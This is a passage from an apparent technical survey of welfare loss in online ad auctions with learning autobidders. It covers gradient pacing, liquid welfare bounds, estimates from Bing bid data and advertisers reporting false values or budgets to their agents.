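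First-price auctions don't have this problem, because the small shop pays $1 whenever it wins with a $1 bid. To win everything, it would have to bid no more than a cent on average, and the big shop could then outbid it at a large profit. That missed profit is included in the big shop's regret. Fikioris and Tardos prove that in first-price auctions with budgets, agents with no regret relative to the best fixed multiplier achieve at least 1/2.41 of the best liquid welfare, even if values change arbitrarily from round to round.

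The proof compares each agent's results with those it would have had using a fixed multiplier of about 0.71. If that multiplier would have used up the agent's budget, each dollar spent would have bought at least $1.41 of value, for a profit of at least 41 cents on almost every dollar of the budget. Otherwise, no lower multiplier would have used up the budget either, and the random-multiplier argument applies as before.

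The true worst case lies between 2 and 2.41. Suppose a car dealer and a café each have $10 to spend on 1,000 impressions, each worth $1 to the dealer and one cent to the café. The best allocation gives the dealer ten impressions and the café the rest, for a liquid welfare of $19.90. If the dealer bids one cent every time and the café bids slightly less, the dealer wins everything and liquid welfare is $10, about half as much. The café has no regret, and the dealer has almost none.

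But when agents have budgets, no algorithm can avoid regret against every possible sequence of rivals' bids. Suppose an agent can buy impressions this morning for half what they are worth. It should save its money if this afternoon's impressions turn out to be much cheaper, but spend everything now if none of them will be worth buying. Gaitonde and colleagues call this the *spend-or-save dilemma*.

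Fikioris and Tardos therefore also study agents that earn at least 1/γ of what the best fixed multiplier would have earned. The bound on the price of anarchy is 1 + √(1 + γ) for γ up to 1.73, and roughly γ + 1/2 for large γ. They give an algorithm that achieves γ = T/B against any rivals, where T is the number of rounds and B is the budget divided by the highest possible value of an impression. An agent with a $100 budget for 1,000 rounds and impressions worth up to $1 would have γ = 10. If every agent did only that well, welfare would be guaranteed to reach less than 10% of the best possible. In a steady market, where values and rivals' bids come from the same distribution in every round, an agent can get γ down to 1.

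### A learning rule that follows the budget

Gaitonde and colleagues take a different approach and study agents that all use *gradient pacing*, a rule that Balseiro and Gur introduced for second-price auctions. An agent with a budget B for T rounds has a target spend of ρ = B/T per round. It keeps a number μ, which starts at zero, and in each round it does the following:

1. It bids v/(1 + μ), where v is the value of the current impression, or its remaining budget if that is smaller.
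2. It observes its payment z, which is zero if it loses.
3. It changes μ to μ + ε(z − ρ), where ε is a small step size, but keeps μ between zero and an upper limit.

Overspending raises μ and lowers the next bid, and underspending does the reverse. The bid multiplier is 1/(1 + μ), the same formula as for a utility maximiser with a binding budget, so μ works as a running estimate of the budget's shadow price. The agent never bids above its value and bids its full value when μ is zero.

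Suppose every impression is worth $10 to the agent, the highest rival bid is always $6, and the auctions are second-price. The agent has a target spend of $3 per round and a step size of 0.1.

| Round | μ | Bid | Payment | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10.00 | $6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | $7.69 | $6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | $6.25 | $6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | $5.26 | $0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | $6.25 | $6 | 0.9 |
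| 6 | 0.9 | $5.26 | $0 | 0.6 |

From the third round on, the agent alternates between winning and losing. Its bids never settle, but it spends an average of exactly $3 per round, which is its target. With a budget of $3,000 for 1,000 rounds, it would run out of money after round 997.

As long as μ hasn't hit either of its limits, the agent's total overspending relative to its target equals the change in μ divided by ε. After six rounds, the agent has spent $24 instead of $18, and the $6 difference equals the 0.6 change in μ divided by an ε of 0.1. If μ rises from zero and later returns to zero, the overspending and underspending in between roughly cancel out.

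### Half the optimum without convergence

If all agents use gradient pacing, expected liquid welfare over the whole period is at least half of the best possible, minus an error that becomes negligible over many rounds. Gaitonde and colleagues prove this without assuming that the multipliers converge.

As before, an agent whose winnings are worth its whole budget contributes all it can. For every other agent, the proof divides the rounds into two groups.

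- While μ is above zero, the agent spends about ρ per round on average. It never pays more than an impression is worth, so it wins at least ρ of value per round. The best allocation can't credit it with more than ρ per round on average, because of its budget.
- While μ is zero, the agent bids its full value. If the best allocation would give it the impression, it either wins or loses to a bidder who pays at least as much as the impression is worth to it.

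In the first group of rounds, the agent does about as well as in the best allocation. In the second, any shortfall is at most the payments. Together these give W ≥ OPT − S, up to the error, where W is liquid welfare, OPT is liquid welfare under the best allocation, and S is total payments. Agents never pay more than they contribute to liquid welfare, so S ≤ W, and therefore 2W ≥ OPT, up to the same error.

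The argument could fail if the best allocation, which credits the agent with at most ρ per round on average, gives it much more in the rounds when μ is zero. The theorem rules this out by assuming that values come from the same distribution in every round and don't depend on earlier rounds. Since μ depends only on the past, it is then independent of the next impression's value. The agents' values within a round can be related in any way, for example because all the agents want to reach the same people. But values that follow a daily or weekly pattern would violate the assumption, and ad markets presumably have many such patterns.

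The total error is proportional to n·v̄·√(T log(v̄nT)), where n is the number of agents, v̄ is the highest possible value and T is the number of rounds. For ten agents and values of up to $1, this expression averages about 4 cents per round over a million rounds, but about 34 cents over 10,000. The paper doesn't give the constant that multiplies it, so these figures show only how quickly the error per round shrinks, not how large it is. The guarantee may be too loose to be useful for short campaigns.

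The theorem covers first-price, second-price and GSP auctions, along with any other *core auction*. In a core auction, if we take bids as true values, no group of bidders could agree with the seller on a different outcome that would leave all of them, including the seller, better off. The theorem covers GSP even though GSP has no finite price of anarchy for value maximisers that set separate bids. That result relied on an agent bidding $101 for a slot worth $1 to it, which gradient pacing rules out. It also relied on a rival bidding low to save slack for another auction, but agents here have no slack to save because they have no return targets.

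Each agent also does reasonably well for its own principal. In a steady market, its regret relative to the best fixed multiplier grows no faster than T^(3/4). If values are at most $1 and we ignore constants, that is about 3 cents per round over a million rounds. In a changing market, where the spend-or-save dilemma rules out low regret, Gaitonde and colleagues compare the agent with the sequence of multipliers that would spend exactly its target in every round. The agent does nearly as well as that sequence if the multipliers in it don't change too much.

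### Adding return targets

Lucier and colleagues extend the result to value maximisers with both a budget and a return target. Their algorithm keeps one multiplier for each limit. In every round, it computes a bid from each multiplier, submits the lower bid, and uses the result to update both multipliers.

Because the agent also updates the multiplier that didn't set the bid, each multiplier keeps a running total of how far the agent is above or below its limit, as μ did for the budget. This update breaks the usual proofs that gradient methods converge, but the proof here uses the running totals and doesn't need to follow the bids themselves. The totals also ensure that the agent never breaks either limit, whereas some earlier algorithms only kept violations small on average.

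If every agent uses this algorithm, expected liquid welfare is again at least half of the best possible, minus an error that becomes negligible over time. This holds for single-slot auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays an amount between the second-highest bid and its own. Some equilibria lose half of the best possible welfare, but Lucier and colleagues point out that learning agents may never reach them. The true worst case for agents using this algorithm could therefore be better than half.

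The algorithm that protects the group's welfare gives each principal a weaker guarantee. In a steady market, regret can grow as fast as T^(7/8), compared with T^(1/2) for earlier algorithms that have no welfare guarantee. Over a million rounds, again ignoring constants, that is about 18 cents per round instead of a tenth of a cent. These are proven upper limits, and the agents may do much better in practice.

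### Why the algorithm matters as well as the regret

Gaitonde and colleagues prove that gradient pacing agents achieve at least half of the best welfare in second-price auctions with budgets. In the example with the small and big shops, 99% of the best welfare is lost in the same kind of auction. The two results are consistent because gradient pacing agents would never bid as the shops' agents did.

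Suppose both shops use gradient pacing with a step size of 0.1. The small shop's target is one cent per round and the big shop's is $1. Both start by bidding $1, and the small shop wins the tie and pays $1. It has overspent by 99 cents, so its μ rises to 0.099 and its next bid is 91 cents. The big shop has not overspent, so its μ stays at zero and it keeps bidding $1.

The big shop now wins 99 rounds in a row, until the small shop's μ has fallen back to zero and they tie again. Over 1,000 rounds, the small shop wins ten impressions for $10 and the big shop wins the other 990. Liquid welfare is $1,000, the best possible, instead of $10.

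Both agents have zero regret in this version too, so an auditor who measured only each agent's regret could not tell a market that achieves 1% of the best liquid welfare from one that achieves all of it. The big shop's agent had no regret when it bid nothing, because bidding its value against a rival that always bid $1 would have made no profit. Gradient pacing makes it bid its value anyway, because it has money left. This puts pressure on the small shop's budget, so the impressions go to the shop that can pay for them.

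The small shop's owner would prefer the first version, in which the shop gets 1,000 impressions for free. The big shop makes nothing in the first version and about $141 in the second, including $99 from the last 99 rounds, when the small shop has run out of money. A principal that could choose its own agent's algorithm might therefore not choose the one that is best for the group.

The proof by Gaitonde and colleagues relies on only a few features of gradient pacing. An agent must update μ as gradient pacing does, never bid above value, and bid its full value whenever μ is zero. Otherwise, it can bid as it likes. They also extend the theorem to several related update rules. A platform that runs every agent could check these features in its own code. The theorem does not cover markets in which some advertisers use outside tools that work differently.

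The choice of algorithm matters less in first-price auctions, where low regret guarantees about 41% of the best liquid welfare even when agents have budgets. An auditor could therefore work from bids, values and budgets without seeing any agent's code. However, the agents would first have to achieve low regret, and their budgets can make that impossible.

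## Estimating the loss from bid data and simulation

A price of anarchy has to hold for the worst market anyone can construct, so it is a poor guide to the loss in any particular market. An auctioneer's record of bids and payments can rule out many of the contrived cases. In *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015) use such a record to derive a guarantee for one market. They define the *distributional price of anarchy* as the ratio of the best possible welfare to actual welfare in the worst market that could have produced the observed bids.

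The method assumes that bidders maximise utility and have no budgets, that their values are independent, and that they bid at equilibrium. It doesn't need to estimate anyone's value.

### From recorded bids to a guarantee

1. For each bidder, replay the recorded auctions with every bid it could have made, keeping the other bids as they were. This gives the share of clicks it would have won at each bid, and the price per click.
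2. For each share from 0% to 100%, find the lowest price per click at which the bidder could have won at least that share. The average of these prices over all shares is the bidder's *average threshold*.
3. Treat the thresholds as if they were values per click, and find the assignment of slots to bidders with the highest total.
4. Divide that total by the seller's revenue to get a ratio, μ.
5. The market achieves at least (1 − e^−μ)/μ of the best possible welfare.

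Suppose two bidders compete in first-price auctions, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $12. In equilibrium each bids half its value, so bids are spread evenly between $0 and $6. A bidder would have to bid $3 to win half the auctions and $6 to win all of them, and its average threshold is $3. The winning bid averages $4, so μ is 0.75 and the guarantee is 70%.

This market loses no welfare, because the bidder with the higher value always bids more. So although the method can show that a loss is small, a weak guarantee doesn't mean the loss is large.

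In a single-slot first-price auction, the average threshold is the average highest rival bid. It can't exceed the average winning bid, so μ is at most 1 and the guarantee is at least 63%, the usual worst-case figure. In other formats μ can be greater than 1.

### Why the thresholds limit the loss

Let v be a bidder's value per click and u its profit per available click. If the bidder could win a share z of the clicks at a price of τ each, it would make z(v − τ) per available click. At equilibrium this is at most u, so τ must be at least v − u/z. A bidder that makes little profit relative to its value must therefore face high prices.

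Averaging over all shares gives a threshold T of at least

v − u + u ln(u/v).

The same expression appeared in the bound for mixed markets. Whatever u is, it implies that

u + T/μ ≥ v · (1 − e^−μ)/μ.

The last step is to multiply v and T by what each bidder would win in the best allocation, then sum over bidders. The right-hand side becomes (1 − e^−μ)/μ times the best possible welfare. The left-hand side is the bidders' profits plus an amount no greater than revenue, since the highest total threshold is μ times revenue. Profits plus revenue equal welfare, which proves the guarantee.

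The proof uses equilibrium only to rule out a profitable switch to another bid. Agents with fixed values and no regret also meet this condition on average, so the guarantee should extend to them, minus any remaining regret.

### Eleven search phrases on Bing

Hoy and colleagues applied the method to a week of auctions for each of eleven search phrases on Microsoft's BingAds. They replayed the auctions with every possible bid in whole cents.

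| Search phrases | μ | Guaranteed share of best welfare | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of the eleven | 0.38 to 0.51 | 78% to 83% | 17% to 22% |
| Phrase 4 | 1.56 | 51% | 49% |
| Phrase 3 | 2.97 | 32% | 68% |

The paper puts the average guarantee at about 80%. That fits the first nine phrases, but the average of all eleven is 73%.

Theory alone gives no guarantee for these auctions, because Bing ranked ads by scores that differed from their click probabilities. If the scores had equaled the click probabilities, the worst-case guarantee would have been about 34%. The data improve the guarantee greatly for most phrases, but for phrase 3 they give a guarantee slightly below that figure.

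These data are about a decade old, and newer published estimates from real bids are hard to find. The results may not apply to today's markets, where many agents maximise value. In the A and B market, A's agent paid $100 for an impression worth $1. An analyst who assumed profit maximisation would conclude that the impression was worth at least $100 to A.

A platform that runs the autobidders could measure the loss more directly than outsiders, who have to infer advertisers' values from bids. It already has each advertiser's budget, return target and predicted values, and could use them to find the best fractional allocation by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem.

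### Inferring values from agents that are still learning

The traditional way to infer a bidder's value is to assume that each bid is the best reply to the others, then work out which value would make that true. This requires each bid to correspond to a single value. It also needs a lot of data. Ignoring constants, its error with a million auctions is about 1%, compared with 0.1% for the threshold method.

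Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, replace the equilibrium assumption with low regret. Suppose a replay of one advertiser's week gives these results:

| | Clicks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A lower bid throughout | 60 | $40 |
| The bids it made | 100 | $100 |
| A higher bid throughout | 120 | $150 |

If the advertiser has no regret, the 40 clicks it gained over the lower bid must be worth at least the extra $60, or $1.50 each. The 20 further clicks it passed up can't be worth more than $50, or $2.50 each. Its value per click is therefore between $1.50 and $2.50. If we allow it $10 of regret over the week, the range widens to between $1.25 and $3.

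Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all possible combinations of value and regret the *rationalizable set*. One way to choose a single estimate is to take the value with the least regret. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) does this for 120 bidders by testing every whole-number value and bid from 1 to 60. Every bidder but one has a single best-fitting value.

In Microsoft's search auctions, Nekipelov and colleagues found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their inferred values. Regret was almost zero for some combinations of ad and keyword, as it would be at equilibrium. It was well above zero for a larger number of combinations, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them.

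Later evidence also favours the low-regret assumption. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) predicted bids on BingAds more accurately with low-regret models than with equilibrium models. The low-regret models were about as accurate as machine-learning forecasts in stable conditions, and considerably more accurate when conditions changed between the training and test periods. But accurate bid predictions are only indirect evidence that the inferred values are right.

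Shading can reduce welfare when advertisers shade by different proportions. Suppose one advertiser values a click at $1 and bids 60 cents, while another values it at 80 cents and bids 72 cents. The second advertiser wins, and 20% of the possible value is lost.

### Simulated agents on Bing data

In a simulation, researchers choose the values themselves. Gaitonde and colleagues used a week of Bing data from April 2022 to simulate agents that use gradient pacing, which adjusts bids to keep spending on target. The data include the campaigns' daily budgets and a random sample of about 2.4 million auctions, with the bid and predicted chance of a click for each campaign that entered.

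Campaigns that entered fewer than 1,000 of the auctions kept their recorded bids. Simulated agents bid for the others, with values proportional to the predicted chance of a click. The researchers simplified each auction to have a single winner and tried both first-price and second-price rules.

They compared gradient pacing with three other learning rules, tuning each one separately:

- Optimistic gradient descent also takes account of how the latest update differs from the one before.
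- Adam, an optimiser widely used to train neural networks, averages past updates and adjusts the size of its steps automatically.
- Multiplicative updating changes the multiplier by a fixed percentage, up or down, depending on whether the last payment was above or below target.

All the agents in each simulation used the same rule. To see how regret grows, the researchers ran through the data up to 100 times, using a random half of the auctions each time. They fitted total regret to T^α, where T is the number of auctions. Average regret goes to zero if α is below 1, and falls faster when α is lower. The table gives α for value maximisers, along with liquid welfare in the paper's normalised units.

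| Learning rule | α, second-price | Liquid welfare, second-price | α, first-price | Liquid welfare, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient pacing | 0.573 | 22.84 | 0.540 | 23.42 |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 0.574 | 22.84 | 0.538 | 23.41 |
| Adam | 0.565 | 22.65 | 0.547 | 23.15 |
| Multiplicative updating | 0.679 | 22.60 | 0.692 | 23.14 |

Gradient pacing did much better than its proven limit, under which regret can grow as fast as T^0.75. Ignoring constants and with values of at most $1, an exponent α of 0.573 means regret of about 0.3 cents per round over a million rounds, compared with about 3 cents at the proven limit.

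For the numbers of auctions in the data, Adam had higher total regret than gradient pacing and about 1% lower liquid welfare, so it was worse both for individual agents and for the group. The paper's introduction describes Adam as having a better regret rate but lower liquid welfare, which might suggest a trade-off between individual advertisers and the group, but the detailed results give little support for one. Adam's α was lower only in second-price auctions, and the difference of 0.008 changes regret by a factor of just 1.12 over a million auctions.

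Even that 1% is a little uncertain. The paper reports it as statistically significant over 1,000 runs, but the welfare differences between gradient pacing and Adam are only 0.19 and 0.27, and the listed standard errors are about 2.2. Those standard errors probably describe the variation between single runs.

The paper doesn't compare welfare with the best possible allocation, so we can't calculate the total loss from its results, but we can calculate a minimum for second-price auctions. The best possible welfare must be at least the 23.42 that gradient pacing achieved under first-price rules, so the second-price market with the same agents lost at least 2.5%.

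*Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023) studies autobidders on synthetic data and also finds that welfare is highest in first-price auctions, followed by GSP and then VCG. Welfare fell in first-price and GSP auctions when agents moved further from a single multiplier, but stayed the same in VCG. For first-price auctions, this agrees with the bounds given earlier.

### Simulations with return targets

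Lucier and colleagues tested their algorithm for agents with both a budget and a return target in twelve artificial markets. Each had 16 agents and ran for 9,000 rounds. The markets combined two auction formats, two budget levels and three ways of drawing values between 0 and 1. Every agent had to win at least 1.5 units of value per unit spent.

Regret again grew more slowly than the theoretical upper bound, even though the agents' multipliers did not always converge. The table gives the fitted α for one agent in each market. The proven upper limit for α is 0.875.

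| Auction and budget per round | Independent, uniform values | Independent, bell-shaped values | Correlated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, 0.15 | 0.743 | 0.768 | 0.739 |
| First-price, 0.25 | no good fit | 0.340 | no good fit |
| Second-price, 0.15 | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.800 |
| Second-price, 0.25 | 0.621 | 0.606 | 0.668 |

In the two markets without a good fit, regret was small but rose and fell over time.

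The researchers also tried an earlier algorithm with stronger regret guarantees and two simple ones that mostly repeat what has worked best so far. The earlier algorithm had somewhat lower regret but slightly broke some of the limits, while the simple ones broke at least one limit badly in every market. Yet all the algorithms produced similar liquid welfare, because liquid welfare caps the value each agent can contribute but doesn't subtract anything if the agent overspends. Anyone using it to compare algorithms therefore needs to check whether the agents stayed within their limits.

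These markets were also unlikely to produce a large loss. The agents had identical budgets and targets, but large losses require advertisers in very different positions. In addition, each round sold one impression worth at most 1, while the agents' combined budgets were 2.4 or 4 per round. At most six of the 16 agents could have spent their whole budgets, so the return target probably limited spending more than the budgets did.

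*Inference Auctions* (2026) estimates the total loss in a different market, where users bid to have AI models process their requests. In its simulations, half of the users' agents bid truthfully, and the rest tried to spend 50% of what truthful bidding would have cost them. Welfare averaged 91% of the benchmark for one type of workload and 93% for another.

### How far apart typical and worst cases can be

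*Simple Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Rich Advertising Auctions* (Aggarwal, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2022) compares a welfare guarantee with the worst case in real data and the average. The paper studies search ads that can include pictures or extra links, and so take up different amounts of space. Choosing the best set of ads for a page is NP-hard, so the paper proposes a faster rule that guarantees at least a third of the best possible welfare.

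They tested practical versions of this rule on about 11,000 real queries from a large search company. One version ranks ads by value per unit of space and another by total value.

| | Value per unit of space | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of best welfare | 95% | 92% |
| Share in the worst query | 60% | 40% |

The paper's introduction gives an average of 97%, but its table of results has no figure that high for these rules. Either average implies a typical loss far below the 67% that the theory allows, but the loss on the worst query is much closer to that limit. An advertiser that depends on a few unusual queries could therefore do much worse than the average suggests.

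The experiment tested only how the auctioneer chooses ads when it knows their values. Strategic or learning agents could add a further loss.

### How estimates go wrong

If researchers treat bids as values, they can miss the whole loss. In a single-slot auction where the highest bidder wins, the winner always appears to be the bidder with the highest value, so the measured loss is zero. In the A and B market, A bid $101 for impression 2 and B bid $100. Researchers using this method would conclude that A was the right winner, although the impression was worth $1 to A and $100 to B.

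Errors in predicted click rates can make a loss appear where there is none. Suppose two ads both have a 2% chance of a click, but the prediction for each is equally likely to be 1.5% or 2.5%, independently of the other. If a benchmark always chooses the ad with the higher prediction, its average predicted click rate is 2.25%. Choosing an ad at random averages 2%, so it appears to lose 11%, although both methods get the same number of clicks on average. Prediction errors can also hide a real loss. If both predictions are 2% but the true chances are 1% and 3%, the measured loss is zero whichever ad wins.

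The Bing simulations used predicted clicks both to set the agents' values and to measure welfare, so they can't detect either problem. Hoy and colleagues simplified by using each bidder's average quality score, though the score varied between auctions. This ignores any loss from showing an ad to the wrong people.

Estimates that assume equilibrium can be wrong if agents are still learning, as many on Bing seemed to be. Even agents that have settled may have reached one of several very different equilibria, as in the shoe and hat shops' market. A simulation that always starts from the same bids may find only one of them.

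In *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Li and Tang (2022) simulated second-price markets and often found big differences between an advertiser's best and worst equilibrium. The differences seemed to shrink as competition increased, but in large, realistic markets the results were still sensitive to small changes in the input values. Researchers can test for both problems by repeating a simulation with different starting bids and slightly different values.

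Replaying old auctions, like measuring regret, ignores how rivals would react. Li and Tang describe a market in which an advertiser tells its agent to pay less per sale and ends up winning more. The agent's lower bids change what rivals pay, and the rivals then adjust their own bids in a chain reaction. A replay with fixed rival bids would predict that the advertiser wins less.

Live experiments include the agents' reactions but can still give the wrong answer. Suppose a platform tries a higher reserve price, the lowest price at which a bidder can win, on half its users. An agent with one return target for all users may respond to the higher prices by bidding less for everyone, including the half whose reserve price didn't change. The difference between the two halves then doesn't show what would happen if the platform raised the reserve price for all users. Li and Tang found this bias in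 simulated tests of second-price auctions, both when they split the users and when they split the advertisers. They expect first-price auctions with a single multiplier and no budgets to avoid the bias when the test splits users, but not when it splits advertisers, who would still compete for the same impressions.

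## When advertisers mislead their own agents or agents make deals

The bounds so far treat each agent's instructions as its principal's true wishes. But a principal can sometimes do better by giving its agent false instructions. The market may then look efficient when measured by the values the agents use, even though impressions go to the wrong advertisers.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, call the choice of instructions a *meta-game*. Each user gives some parameters to a learning agent, and the agents then play each other repeatedly. Each user's payoff is the average result, measured by that user's true preferences. A no-regret agent only learns to do well against whatever its rivals do, while its user can also anticipate how the rivals' agents will react.

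In one of their examples, two firms' agents decide how much to produce. With the numbers scaled up, the price is $120 minus the total number of units, and each unit costs $60 to make. The last column adds what buyers gain, which is what they were willing to pay minus the price.

| Costs reported to the agents | Units made | Price | Firms' profits | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both $60 (true) | 20 and 20 | $80 | $400 and $400 | $800 |
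| $45 and $60 | 30 and 15 | $75 | $450 and $225 | $1,012.50 |
| Both $48 | 24 and 24 | $72 | $288 and $288 | $1,152 |

If one firm understates its cost, its agent makes too many units, but the rival's agent responds by making fewer, and the firm earns $50 more. The rival has the same incentive. At the equilibrium of the meta-game, both report $48, and each earns 28% less than if both had been honest. The buyers gain more than the firms lose, so whether the false reports reduce welfare depends on whether welfare includes the buyers. The same question comes up in auctions, where it is whether to include the seller.

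In other small games that Kolumbus and Nisan study, the users end up better off than under honest reports, or exactly as well off.

### False values in second-price auctions

Suppose a café values each impression at $4 and a gym values it at $5. Each reports its value to its own agent, and the two agents bid against each other in thousands of second-price auctions. If both report honestly, the gym wins almost every time and the café gets nothing.

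The café can do better by telling its agent that an impression is worth $10. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated agents with reported values in this ratio. The agents used the method described earlier, which gives more weight to bids that have done well. The agent with the higher report soon won every auction and paid an average of about $2.70 on this scale. The café would therefore make about $1.30 per impression.

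The price is so low because the gym's agent stops learning. In theory it should bid $5, but once the café's agent always bids more than that, every bid the gym's agent could make earns nothing, so its bids stay scattered between $0 and $5. The more the café exaggerates, the sooner the gym's agent stops learning, and the average price falls towards half of the gym's reported value.

The café wins impressions that are worth more to the gym, so 20% of the welfare is lost when measured by true values, but none is lost when measured by reported values. Methods that infer values from bids could also miss the loss, since the agents bid based on the reported values.

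The gym can't profitably exaggerate in return, because to win it would have to report more than $10 and then pay about $5 or more. If the gym stays honest, the café gains only if an impression is worth more than about $2.50 to the café, which limits the welfare loss to roughly half. But the gym loses either way, so it has no particular reason to be honest. If it reported $1, even a shop that valued impressions at 60 cents could profitably keep it out, and 88% of the welfare would be lost.

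These results are for two bidders with fixed values. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the effect on prices to be smaller with many advertisers whose values vary, but they say it is far from clear that the effect would be small.

### Why first-price auctions reward honest values

In a first-price auction, the café's agent would still win by reporting $10, but it would pay about $5 for something worth $4. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the agent with the higher reported value wins and pays roughly the other's reported value. For the users, this is equivalent to a second-price auction, so honest reports are best, the gym wins, and no welfare is lost.

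The proof assumes two agents that rarely choose bids with a clearly worse record than some alternative. It also assumes that the long-run mix of bids settles down, although the authors suspect this isn't necessary.

When the first-price auction sells two slots, advertisers no longer always do best by reporting their true values to their agents. In one example, the lower slot gets half as many clicks and both advertisers value a click equally. At equilibrium, one advertiser reports as high a value as it can and the other reports about 54% of its true value. The seller gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% if both advertisers had been honest, and the advertisers keep the other 89%. Misreporting shifts value from the seller to the advertisers without reducing the total, because with equal values it doesn't matter who gets the top slot. Each advertiser would prefer to be the one that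 exaggerates, but if both do, both lose money.

### False targets and budgets

Advertisers usually give autobidders limits instead of values. Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2024), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, call an auction *auto-bidding incentive compatible* if no value maximiser can gain by reporting a false limit. Even the worst equilibrium after an honest report must give the advertiser at least as much value as the best equilibrium after a false report in which it stays within its true limit.

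Second-price auctions fail this test. We can recast one of the paper's examples as a bakery and a florist competing for three impressions. The bakery is willing to pay up to 60 cents per dollar of value, and the florist up to 70 cents.

| | Impression 1 | Impression 2 | Impression 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the bakery | $40 | $30 | $20 |
| Value to the florist | $10 | $13 | $100 |

The bakery can win more by telling its agent to pay no more than 40 cents per dollar.

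| | Bakery reports 60 cents (true) | Bakery reports 40 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery's multiplier | 1 | 1.6 |
| Florist's multiplier | 2.38 | 1.2 |
| Bakery wins | impression 1 | impressions 1 and 2 |
| Seller's revenue | $73.80 | $59.60 |
| Liquid welfare by true targets | $103.10 | $112.00 |

After the honest report, impressions 1 and 2 together would cost the bakery $54.74, but it can pay at most $42 for them. After the false report, the florist's agent bids about half as much, and the bakery gets both for $27.60. The paper doesn't calculate welfare, but by its numbers, the false report raises liquid welfare to the maximum, because impression 2 goes to the bakery, which could pay up to $18 for it, compared with $9.10 for the florist. Only the florist and the seller are worse off.

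In a similar example with budgets, an advertiser with $20 to spend reports a budget of only $10 and wins three impressions instead of two. Liquid welfare stays at $69 because each advertiser's winnings are worth more than its budget in both cases, but revenue falls from $54.11 to $30.

The problem extends beyond second-price auctions. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that advertisers can also gain from reporting false limits in first-price auctions with separate bids, and in any truthful auction that always sells, treats bidders alike and responds only to the ratios between bids. But their first-price example is extreme, with one advertiser's budget 1,200 times the other's. They also show that two advertisers have no reason to lie if their values vary across impressions in a similar enough way. They take this to mean that advertisers gain little from a false report when competition for every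 impression is strong.

### Cautious and optimistic advertisers

The bakery's honest report could also have led to the better equilibrium, in which it wins both impressions. The false report helps only by ruling out the worse equilibrium. In *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Liaw and Zhu (2025) therefore object that the strict test compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. They propose two milder tests, one in which a cautious advertiser compares the worst equilibrium after each report, and one in which an optimistic advertiser compares the best.

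Second-price auctions pass both tests for advertisers with return targets. The proof covers any number of advertisers if agents set separate bids, but only two if they use uniform bidding. For the cautious test with separate bids, Liaw and Zhu start from the worst equilibrium after an honest report. They construct an equilibrium for the stricter target where the advertiser wins only some of those impressions. In it, the winners bid so high that nobody can take an impression from them.

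Liaw and Zhu also allow lower bids than Alimohammadi and colleagues do in the bakery example. Under their assumptions, the bakery could win nothing at worst and impressions 1 and 2 at best, whether it reported 60 cents or 40, so neither a cautious nor an optimistic bakery would gain by lying. If advertisers are honest for these reasons, the earlier bound of 2 applies to their true targets.

The theorems don't cover budgets, and with budgets even a cautious advertiser can gain by misreporting. In the budget example, with multipliers capped at 1, an honest report of $20 can yield two or three impressions, while a report of $10 always yields three. The milder tests also don't account for how agents move from one equilibrium to another. An advertiser that changes its target during a campaign could still benefit from the kind of chain reaction Li and Tang found.

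### Why uniform bidding makes first-price auctions safe

If agents must use one multiplier in first-price auctions, no advertiser gains from reporting a false limit. An agent pays its multiplier times the value of everything it wins, so under a return target its multiplier equals the reported limit on cost per dollar of value. Reporting a stricter target lowers the agent's own bids and doesn't affect anyone else's. Reporting a looser one may cause the agent to violate the true target.

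Budgets need a longer argument, which Alimohammadi and colleagues build on earlier work by Conitzer and colleagues:

1. There is a unique equilibrium, in which every agent has the highest multiplier that is possible while all the agents stay within their limits.
2. If one advertiser reports a larger budget, the old multipliers still satisfy everyone's limits. The new equilibrium multipliers are therefore at least as high as the old ones.
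3. Prices can then only stay the same or rise. The other agents were already at their limits, so they can't win anything more.
4. Any impression that changes hands therefore goes to the advertiser that raised its budget.

Understating a budget reverses these steps, so an advertiser that does so can only lose impressions. The earlier finding that value maximisers with return targets lose no welfare in this format therefore holds for their true targets as well as their reported ones. But the model assumes each advertiser runs a single campaign. An advertiser could split its campaign in two to get two multipliers and escape the restriction.

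### Choosing a budget strategically

An advertiser that cares about profit may have no true budget to report, so it has to pick one, and the best choice depends on what its rivals pick. Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, study this choice in first-price auctions. Each advertiser gives its agent a budget and a maximum bid, and the agents reach the market-clearing pacing equilibrium mentioned earlier.

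Suppose a car maker values a large block of identical impressions at $300 and a bus company values it at $200. Both report these values as their maximum bids. If neither sets a budget, the car maker's agent buys the whole block for $300, which leaves no profit. The advertisers can do better by setting budgets of $72 and $48. Their agents then spend the full budgets and divide the block in proportion to them, 60% to 40%.

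| | No budgets | Budgets of $72 and $48 |
|---|---|---|
| Car maker's profit | $0 | $108 |
| Bus company's profit | $0 | $32 |
| Seller's revenue | $300 | $120 |
| Total welfare | $300 | $260 |

The seller loses $180. The advertisers gain $140 of this, and the other $40 is lost because the bus company gets impressions that are worth more to the car maker. These budgets are an equilibrium. The car maker could get the whole block by raising its budget to $200, but its profit would fall to $100. Another equilibrium, in which both set budgets of $200 and the car maker gets the whole block, has no welfare loss.

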